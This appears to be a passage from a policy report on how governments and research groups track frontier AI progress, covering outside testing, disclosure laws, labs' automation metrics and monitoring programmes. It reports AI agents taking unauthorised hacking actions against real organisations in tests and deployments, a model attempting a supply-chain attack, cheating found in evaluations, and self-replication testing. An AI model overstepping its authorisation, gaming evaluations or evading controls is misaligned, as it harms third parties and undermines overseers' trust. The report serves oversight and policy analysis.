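Outside testers can check some of a company's claims if they get the model before customers do. The UK AI Security Institute does this under voluntary agreements with the main developers. The company decides which version to provide and for how long, which affects the results. For example, a model with all its safeguards may refuse tasks it is able to do.

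In September 2026, the institute's access to the newest models became uncertain. The Indian Express refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

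On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine says testing resumed after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States, but ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The letter is good evidence that the institute lacked one important model, but not that it lacked all of them.

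Narayan did not list every model under evaluation, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute had obtained Mythos 5.1. The institute has tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network, so it has access to at least one other recent American model. Narayan said he was very confident that testing the latest models would be possible, but acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology cannot assume any arrangement is permanent.

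If the strongest new models are missing from a series of test results, progress can appear to slow even when it has not. Programmes that rely on voluntary access should therefore record which models they could not test, as well as the scores of those they could.

### Reports before and during training

Access to a finished model also comes too late for some purposes. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023) made this argument the week Britain secured promises of "early access" from three leading laboratories. It proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would send the government "training run reports" on their most compute-intensive or most general models.

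A company would send a first report before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and after it. The reports would cover two subjects:

- **Capabilities:** the model's intended uses, and the results of every evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking.
- **Compute:** the number of operations, the training time, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and where they are.

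Suppose a company trains a model for three months, then tests and uses it internally for two months before release. A report sent a month before training gives officials six months' notice before customers get the model, whereas lending the model to testers a month before release gives only one month. Officials cannot learn from the report what the model will be able to do, because the model does not exist yet, but they can learn the planned compute, which outsiders can usually estimate only after release.

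Mulani and Whittlestone thought early access should complement these reports, not replace them. Companies run some evaluations that governments lack the skill or staff to repeat, and nobody can learn how much compute a model needed just by using it. The pilot would have been small, with one policy manager and two technical experts reading the reports and passing recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and security advisers.

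They also identified two risks. Sensitive information might leak to competitors or criminals, so only a few trusted officials would see the unredacted reports. Companies might also run fewer tests if they had to report bad results, so the government might have to promise to limit how it used the information, perhaps with some protection from liability. Mulani and Whittlestone kept the scheme voluntary partly because mandatory or duplicated requests could reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared.

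### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in asking developers for information about the future. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic, or large-scale, risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can meet their obligations by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice.

For most risks, companies that sign the code must set measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do, and estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. A company whose best model is in the second tier for hacking, for example, must estimate when it will have one in the third. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates form part of the company's safety framework,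 which it sends unredacted to the European AI Office within five business days of finalising it.

Dated forecasts of measurable events would let someone score a company's foresight later. The AI Office could do the scoring, but outsiders will see only what companies publish, and the code requires them to publish only summaries, where necessary. The forecasts can also become outdated, because models can change a great deal in a year and companies have to reassess their frameworks only once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate.

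Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. They can redact only what national security laws require, and can deliver most of it up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim version. The report includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
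- how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models
- the methods it plans to use to improve the model over the next six months, and how the capabilities of later models may differ
- discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as new scaling laws or much more efficient designs.

The company must normally update the report every six months while the model is among its most capable on the market. These updates give the AI Office some notice of the next generation of models. But the company has to report on a model only when it releases it, so a model that stays inside the company may appear only as part of the company's plans.

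The experts who chaired the drafting doubted that the AI Office could make full use of such material. They praised its staff but said that, because of constant deadlines, nobody had the job of tracking developments in frontier AI and working out what they meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

The American state laws concentrate on safety procedures and incidents. The main duties compare as follows:

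| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Internal use | Included in the Model Report | Risk summary, normally every three months | Risk summary, normally every three months | Regular risk summaries |
| Incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
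| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company explains how far it used any | Company explains how far it used any | Annual audits from 2028 |

The risk summaries are the closest these state laws come to a regular report on unreleased models. In California, large developers send them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services and can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state has to agree to the change. Both laws require a summary of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither requires the company to state how capable the model is or how much research it does.

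The RAISE Act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, but it covers ownership, addresses and contacts, which are of little use to a scanner. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is about 0.03% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 a new state office will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined incident information.

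Illinois's law also takes effect in January 2027. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the state's emergency management agency will receive risk summaries, and both the agency and the attorney general will receive incident reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law as the first in America to require annual independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) states that this requirement begins in January 2028. The audits check compliance, so they may show whether a company's safety reports are trustworthy, but an auditor could approve every procedure without learning when the next large advance will come.

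The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these definitions can leave out. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. IFP argues that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Both laws define a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is open to dispute. The European code sets a lower threshold, requiring a signatory to report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

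Reporting deadlines are also of little use when the company has not noticed the incident. Neal Swaelens, head of the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. He wants governments to combine mandatory reporting with monitoring of agents as they work. The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but has not yet settled many of the details.

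None of the early laws targets the automation of research, and CSET found that evidence on it still depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. Such reports would cover a capability before it had caused any harm, which makes them much more useful for early warning than most incident reports.

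### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by industry coordination and international cooperation on the pace of development. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

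An evaluator who works inside a company for months could follow models through training, compare official claims with internal records and ask staff about failures. METR's study inside Anthropic gives some idea of what this can achieve. It found that progress there had sped up, whereas IFP reports that in August Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration. Both results can be right, because METR studied one company and a narrower range of work, but METR's finding required inside access.

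The public still sees much less than evaluators do, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed. How far readers should trust embedded evaluators depends on who selects and pays them, whether the company can end their access, and who decides what they publish. The European code offers a useful precedent on publication, because companies can't normally delay the release of independent evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. It also gives these evaluators access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

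Governments could also place their own staff inside frontier companies. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to do this. The staff would learn about major research projects and internal uses of AI as they happened, and could report to officials able to act on the information. The company would not pay their salaries, but they would still depend on its cooperation unless Congress gave them a right of entry.

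### How laboratories measure AI's share of research

The best-known figures on AI R&D automation come from the companies themselves:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of the code added to the company's shared codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
| Anthropic's R&D index | Share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
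| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | A system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this level |

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the code figure, which is the easiest to count and probably the least informative, because research involves much more than writing code. If coding took a third of a team's time and Claude wrote 80% of the code instantly, the team would save only 27% of its time and work about 1.4 times as fast. Time spent checking Claude's code would reduce the gain.

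The R&D index is more relevant to a scanner because it concerns who directs the work. Its weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude led 18% of the work, and the rating model correctly identified all of that but also counted a tenth of the rest as Claude-led, the index would show 26%. A constant error rate cannot explain the rise, however, because it would have put the February figure at 10% or more, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. The increase could still be misleading if the company changed the rating model or the mix of work between the two dates. An outside team could test this by rating a random sample of work from each month.

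OpenAI's claim concerns a threshold, so it gives no rate of change. OpenAI presents its evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026) and stresses that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and real interns also need help, but it shows how much supervision an "automated" researcher can require. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

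Controlled comparisons avoid some of these problems. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety, with similar time limits of five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. This is more direct evidence of research ability than a count of code, but it covers only two people and one problem, and Anthropic again ran the test itself.

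A company's measurements of itself can err in either direction, since high figures may attract investors and recruits and low ones may help it avoid regulation. Nobody can compare the two companies' progress with these measures, because one counts code and leadership and the other announces a milestone. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories develop standard measures now, in a form they could later share. They expect individual companies to hesitate, since a company that publishes alone risks its reputation and competitive position, so they suggest industry agreements or government-run sharing.

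### Secrecy and disclosure

IFP proposes that companies make five kinds of information public:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them
- how well AI systems perform research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how it manages the risks, and what incidents have occurred
- the documents that specify how its models should behave.

The third would be the most useful for horizon scanning. It includes the number of human research staff, how often people review or correct AI work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Scanners could regularly calculate this lead to estimate directly how much notice they are missing.

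Companies have good reason for secrecy, because competitors could copy a successful method and foreign intelligence services already want American companies' research. IFP replies that most leading companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already. It argues that the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity of that information, but accepts that some breakthroughs should remain secret.

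The argument is strongest for figures that describe results. A rival learns little about how to build a better model from the news that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's R&D, although it might respond by racing harder. The argument is weaker for some other items on IFP's list, such as how a company divides its compute between different kinds of training, because this could show a competitor where to invest. IFP's belief that rivals already know such things is plausible, but a company can't take the information back if IFP is wrong.

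Confidential reports to a government can alert officials without making laboratories' methods public, but outside researchers can't check the figures or use them to improve forecasts. A sensible compromise would be for laboratories to publish a few standard results and send the details to a small, secure team of the kind Mulani and Whittlestone proposed.

IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require disclosure of risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications, but it recommends against legal mandates for the figures on capabilities and automation, which include most of the useful ones. It hopes that employees and industry bodies will restore the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published detailed information about how it had built GPT-3. The competitive pressure that Sarma and colleagues describe makes this doubtful. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* that the public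 needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside laboratories, and that information about specific risks and incidents is not enough. If companies agree but fear the disadvantage of publishing first, a legal duty to report a few standard figures would remove it.

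## How have governments run such programmes?

Britain began its work on frontier AI around the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote scenarios to help officials think about the years to 2030. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened the same month, tests models that companies have built. Other governments have since created programmes, a few of which only inform officials, while others are meant to lead to a decision.

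### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is built on five uncertainties: how capable the best models become, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how countries get along. Its staff consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for this report and a companion paper on risks. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 32 combinations. GO-Science chose five and wrote a story about each:

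| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models | Misuse and accidents |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow systems under the control of technology firms | Automation and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems with many owners, including authoritarian states | Tools built for malicious use |
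| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems throughout the economy | One system may be too general to test fully |
| AI Disappoints | Slower progress than many expected | Disappointed investors and patchy use |

The scenarios leave out any new British policy, so officials can add one and see how well it works in each. For example, a safety law that applied only to the company that first develops a model might work where a few firms control the best systems. It would work badly in the first scenario, where anyone can download and alter a powerful model. GO-Science points out that the law might then have to cover later developers and users too.

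GO-Science wrote no favourable scenario, because it wanted each one to give officials problems to solve. It acknowledges that it worked quickly to be ready for the summit and may have missed evidence. It also stresses that the scenarios are not predictions. A department can use them to find fragile policies, but to know when to act, it would also need someone to choose indicators that show which scenario is getting closer.

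### The AI Security Institute

AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, and describes its funding only as "substantial". It evaluated over 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

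The Trends Report made part of this work public. The UK government said it would use the report to inform policy and guide its work with developers. AISI cannot order a company to do anything. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it hopes to help companies agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, and that it is not seeking to impose requirements.

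The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best score any model had reached so far. This line can never fall, so it would hide a period in which new models got worse. It also favours lucky results, though repeating each task reduces this effect. AISI did not set out to compare companies. It kept the details of its most dangerous tests secret, so readers can follow the general trend but can't repeat much of the work.

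| Skill | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice with under a year's experience | Below 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Below 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | 60% above them in 2025 |
| Eleven tests of self-replication skills | Below 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025, for two models |

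### Hacking and software

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. Models did much worse in a simulated computer network where an attacker has to find nine hidden pieces of text, called flags, in a long series of steps. AISI published results for the first three flags, which show that models increasingly found the easiest one but seldom found the second or third.

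AISI also examined how much its own methods affected the scores. Two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup reached a 25% success rate while processing about 13% as much text as the ordinary one needed. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing during a test changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. A change in the software or a higher computing limit can therefore be mistaken for progress in the models themselves.

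The Trends Report's results on long attacks went out of date quickly. At Christmas 2025, an official could have concluded from them that models could not manage such attacks, but by early May 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

### Biology, chemistry and self-replication

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each of biology and chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set, so a model that scores 60% higher than they did gets about 61%. Models first outscored these experts in early 2024.

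AISI also asked models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders marked them out of ten, and a score below five meant that an essential part was missing. Models began writing workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of these tested in a laboratory to check the graders' marks. This check matters because AISI uses AI graders for other tests and is still studying how far to trust them.

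The odds that people without scientific training would write a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high when they used a frontier model as when they used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

Writing instructions is also easier than carrying them out. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This pattern does not prove that the model made the difference, because keener or more careful people may have asked more questions. In another test, models could find the pieces of DNA needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete the design, for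 example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

AISI assessed self-replication with 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, its benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best models did well on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but were poor at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. An average score of 60% is a poor measure of a model's chance of success, because a real attempt would need every step to work unnoticed. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself without instructions.

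### What happened after the first edition

AISI promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but its list of publications to 26 October 2026 contains about 40 posts from that year and no second edition. The posts come out faster than a large report could, and many name the model that AISI tested. In September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI's only consistent series across all the subjects still ends with models from October 2025.

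The testing has also caused the kind of harm it is meant to warn about. In 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI hacking evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. On 1 October it described changes to its test security and said there was more to do. It had also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Governments need better containment as well as harder tests as models become more capable.

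### The American testing centre

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The 2025 renaming also changed the centre's purpose. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre was to promote American competitiveness, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It would assess American and foreign systems and look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones, such as backdoors that let an outsider take control.

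Its September 2025 evaluation used 19 benchmarks to compare four American models with three from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The best American model was ahead on almost all the benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In July 2026 the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models, which run on their developers' own systems.

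A lag like this can give governments early warning. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern continues, a government that tests a closed model today can estimate when anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability. The American centre also has the job of promoting American AI, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. Joint tests with another country are a partial check on that.

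The centre has moved closer to the president's staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information, a news website, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The report also said that two White House officials had been helping to manage the centre for six months. Test results may now reach decision-makers sooner, but the testers have less protection if a result is politically awkward.

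The public learns little about some of this work. A NIST consortium that advises on AI measurement had grown to about 280 members by May 2026, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### The Pentagon's futures committee

The American law that comes closest to ordering horizon scanning for AI by name is the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many of which aim to speed up the use of AI. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) told the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 to look further ahead. The committee must analyse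 the forecast development of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), including:

- current and emerging models, including frontier models and "world models", which represent how an environment behaves
- agentic algorithms
- neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain
- uses of cognitive science in AI development
- new chip designs, and the infrastructure that future systems will need.

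The committee must also assess how America's adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI, and plan how the department will adopt and control such systems. Lawfare points out that the law does not define AGI. The law also sets no thresholds for the committee to watch, so members could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI was close.

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The law names 13 senior officials as members, and the department can add others. The members have the authority to act on a warning, but they all have other demanding jobs, and the law requires only one meeting every three months. The committee could meet as few as three times between its launch deadline and its reporting deadline.

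The report is not due until 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish it, except for any classified annex. Congress will then be able to compare the report with later events, but only briefly, because the committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a second group, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to study risks, opportunities and the right federal response, including how companies report breaches. If that period began on the day of the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the committee's report is due. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, among the force's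 leaders. The holder of his post also sits on the futures committee, which gives the two groups an easy way to share findings.

### Europe's alerts and China's collectors

Under Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The European Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

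The Commission does not have to do any of this. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the absence of a public one is weak evidence that the panel has never sent any. The panel has to connect its suspicion to a particular model, so the procedure suits a problem with that model better than an early sign in the research literature.

China has long concentrated on scientific and technical literature. *China's STI Operations* (William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, CSET, 2021) describes the country's science and technology intelligence (STI) system. State institutes collect foreign journals, patents, conference papers and technical reports, which specialists analyse for officials, researchers and companies. One of the main bodies, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from the 1950s.

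Hannas and Chang argue that China turns to open sources first, while American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. They proposed a national centre for science and technology analysis in the United States. IARPA's FUSE programme had worked on a similar problem, but only as a temporary research project. Like every method based on publications, the Chinese approach finds less about frontier AI as companies publish less.

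### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned business leaders that AI would change hacking sooner than industry expected: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. Six officials signed the three-page statement, including the heads of the British and Australian cyber security centres.

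They did not say exactly what would happen in those months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted the warning to mean that the hacking abilities of restricted models would be widely available within the year. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, which relied on the Guardian, described models capable of taking down governments and businesses. Neither claim appears in the statement, which predicts that frontier models will exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence. The prediction has no threshold or date, so nobody can score it properly.

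The officials cited no test results or incidents, and CyberScoop noted that they did not specifically refer to classified sources. They may still have had good evidence. The Decoder reports that American intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic employees were working with the National Security Agency, whose cyber security director was one of the signatories. There was also public evidence, as AISI had already reported large improvements in multi-step attacks and CyberScoop put open-source models only six to eight months behind the leading companies.

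CyberScoop's reading can at least be tested. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should match Mythos Preview in hacking between August and November. Kimi K3's result in July does not settle the question, because it came before that period and the comparison was with the leading American models in general.

In the warning, the agencies asked organisations to remove unnecessary internet connections, install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, control access and rehearse for breaches. They acknowledged that "these actions are not new". Little of this effort would be wasted if the warning was wrong, since the same steps protect against ordinary criminals. But a board that had ignored the advice for years had little new reason to follow it, apart from the agencies' word.

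The Trump administration had already gone much further, blocking foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly before the statement. CyberScoop says a threat report from Amazon persuaded the administration to put export controls on Fable 5, although older Claude models and open-source Chinese models could already do what Amazon described. If that is right, officials restricted one model because of an ability that was already widespread, the kind of mistake that comparing a new model with older ones is meant to prevent.

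The first official evidence on what followed came in November, in the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 337 of them needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, says that the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack. Attackers were using AI to find and exploit familiar weaknesses faster and on a larger scale.

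These findings do not contradict the June warning, because a large rise in speed could transform hacking without any new technique. They are also a poor test of the warning, since only ten weeks of the year came after it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits the warning better, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during a company's test, not for criminals or a hostile state.

It is equally hard to tell whether anyone acted on the warning. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment in the NCSC's free service for detecting attacks rose by 52% over the year, and certifications under its basic security scheme by almost 20%. Most of that year had passed before the agencies published their statement, and other events, such as the costly 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, may have frightened companies more. Monthly figures from before and after June would be much more useful.

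The NCSC was more specific in November than the Five Eyes agencies had been in June. It made a checkable forecast that someone will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Its other forecast for 2028, that states will be able to use AI in their cyber operations, is much less useful because the Five Eyes agencies had said in June that adversaries were already using AI.

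### Speed, independence and openness

| Programme | Speed | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science scenarios | Published two months after the summit | Government staff with outside experts | Full public report |
| AISI | Frequent posts, but no second Trends Report by late October 2026 | Government body that needs companies' cooperation | Public summaries; secret details of dangerous tests |
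| American testing centre | Tests individual models | Increasingly close to the White House | Some public assessments |
| Pentagon committee | At least four meetings a year, one report | Senior officials who will also use the technology | Public report with a possible secret annex |
| EU scientific panel | Can send an alert at any time | Members independent of AI providers | No duty under Article 90 to publish alerts |
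| Chinese institutes | Continuous collection | State bodies | Work mainly for domestic users |
| Five Eyes statement | One short warning | Intelligence and security agencies | Public warning without the evidence |

It is often hard to publish both quickly and openly. A security agency can warn the public in a few pages because it does not show its evidence, while AISI needs time to run tests and remove dangerous details. AISI's short posts are a reasonable compromise, and a quarterly table of results from the same core tests would let readers follow the trend again without another large report.

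Independence from companies is different from independence from politicians. The European panel has the strongest formal protection from the industry, but it depends on the Commission to act. AISI knows the models much better because companies give it early access, which they could withdraw. The Pentagon committee can change defence policy without anyone's permission, but its members also have to get AI into use quickly, and nobody outside the department has to review their judgement before it reaches Congress.

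These governments have mostly avoided statements that could turn out to be wrong. GO-Science says its scenarios are not predictions, AISI says its Trends Report is not a forecast, and the Five Eyes agencies gave neither a threshold nor a firm date. Caution is understandable in a field that changes so fast, but an official deciding how seriously to take the next warning has almost no record of how accurate earlier ones were. The Pentagon committee could start such a record in January by attaching dates and probabilities to a few measurable events.

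## How have research groups and international panels run theirs?

Governments get much of their evidence about AI from a few outside bodies. Epoch AI and METR gather new data. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, tests Chinese and Western models side by side. Stanford University's AI Index compiles figures each year, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on scales that experts designed. The International AI Safety Report and a new United Nations (UN) panel assess what others have published and run no tests themselves.

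| Body | Coverage | Updates | Funding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models, chips, data centres, benchmark scores | Near-daily for models | Mostly one foundation; some paid work for AI companies | Training compute missing for most models |
| METR | Frontier models, mainly on software tasks | Irregular | Donations; free use of companies' models | Some major models never measured |
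| AI Index | Research, performance, investment, policy | Yearly | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI | Dates quickly |
| OECD indicators | Nine human abilities | First edition in June 2025 | Member governments | Broad levels hide gradual progress |
| Concordia AI | 15 developers, four kinds of risk | Quarterly | Social enterprise; says it takes no government money | Results about two months old on arrival |
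| International AI Safety Report | General-purpose AI, its risks and safeguards | Yearly, with interim updates | British government runs the secretariat | Depends on published research |
| UN panel | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI | Yearly | UN secretariat support | Depends on published research |

### Following a model into Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's staff find new models for their database by watching the news, AI companies' announcements and benchmark results. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it learns from data, someone has trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists.

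Staff then decide whether to mark the model as notable. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result on a worthwhile task or great historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $500 million to train, the threshold would be $5 million. Because the threshold rises with the highest training cost, yearly counts of notable models are not all based on the same one.

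Staff normally need a recognised benchmark, such as one with at least 100 citations, to show that a model is the best at something. Models with entirely new abilities, which are of particular interest to a horizon scanner, may have no such benchmark. However, staff can accept other convincing evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast.

Epoch AI's *Records* explains each field using one of the best-documented entries, Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. Meta had reported 1,720,320 hours of work by Nvidia A100 chips. Multiplying that by the chip's speed and an assumed utilisation of 40% gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations instead, based on the model's 70 billion parameters and a single pass through two trillion training tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³. The entry records 8.1 × 10²³, roughly halfway between, and includes both calculations in a notes field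 where users can check them. It is also labelled "confident" and lists an estimated training cost of $1.1 million.

Few entries are this complete. In late November 2026 the database had 3,731 models, of which 38% had a figure for training compute, 23% a chip count and 6% a cost. Companies choose what to publish, so the gaps are not random. An analysis limited to models with known compute will over-represent the developers that disclose the most.

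Epoch AI's staff add prominent models to their database within days of release, but less prominent ones can take months. *Database updates* explains that they often enter a model first and estimate its compute later. The database grew by 186 models between mid-June and late November, or slightly more than one a day. Language and vision models since 2018 are the best covered, while specialised fields such as audio generation have larger gaps.

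### Sizing a data centre from above

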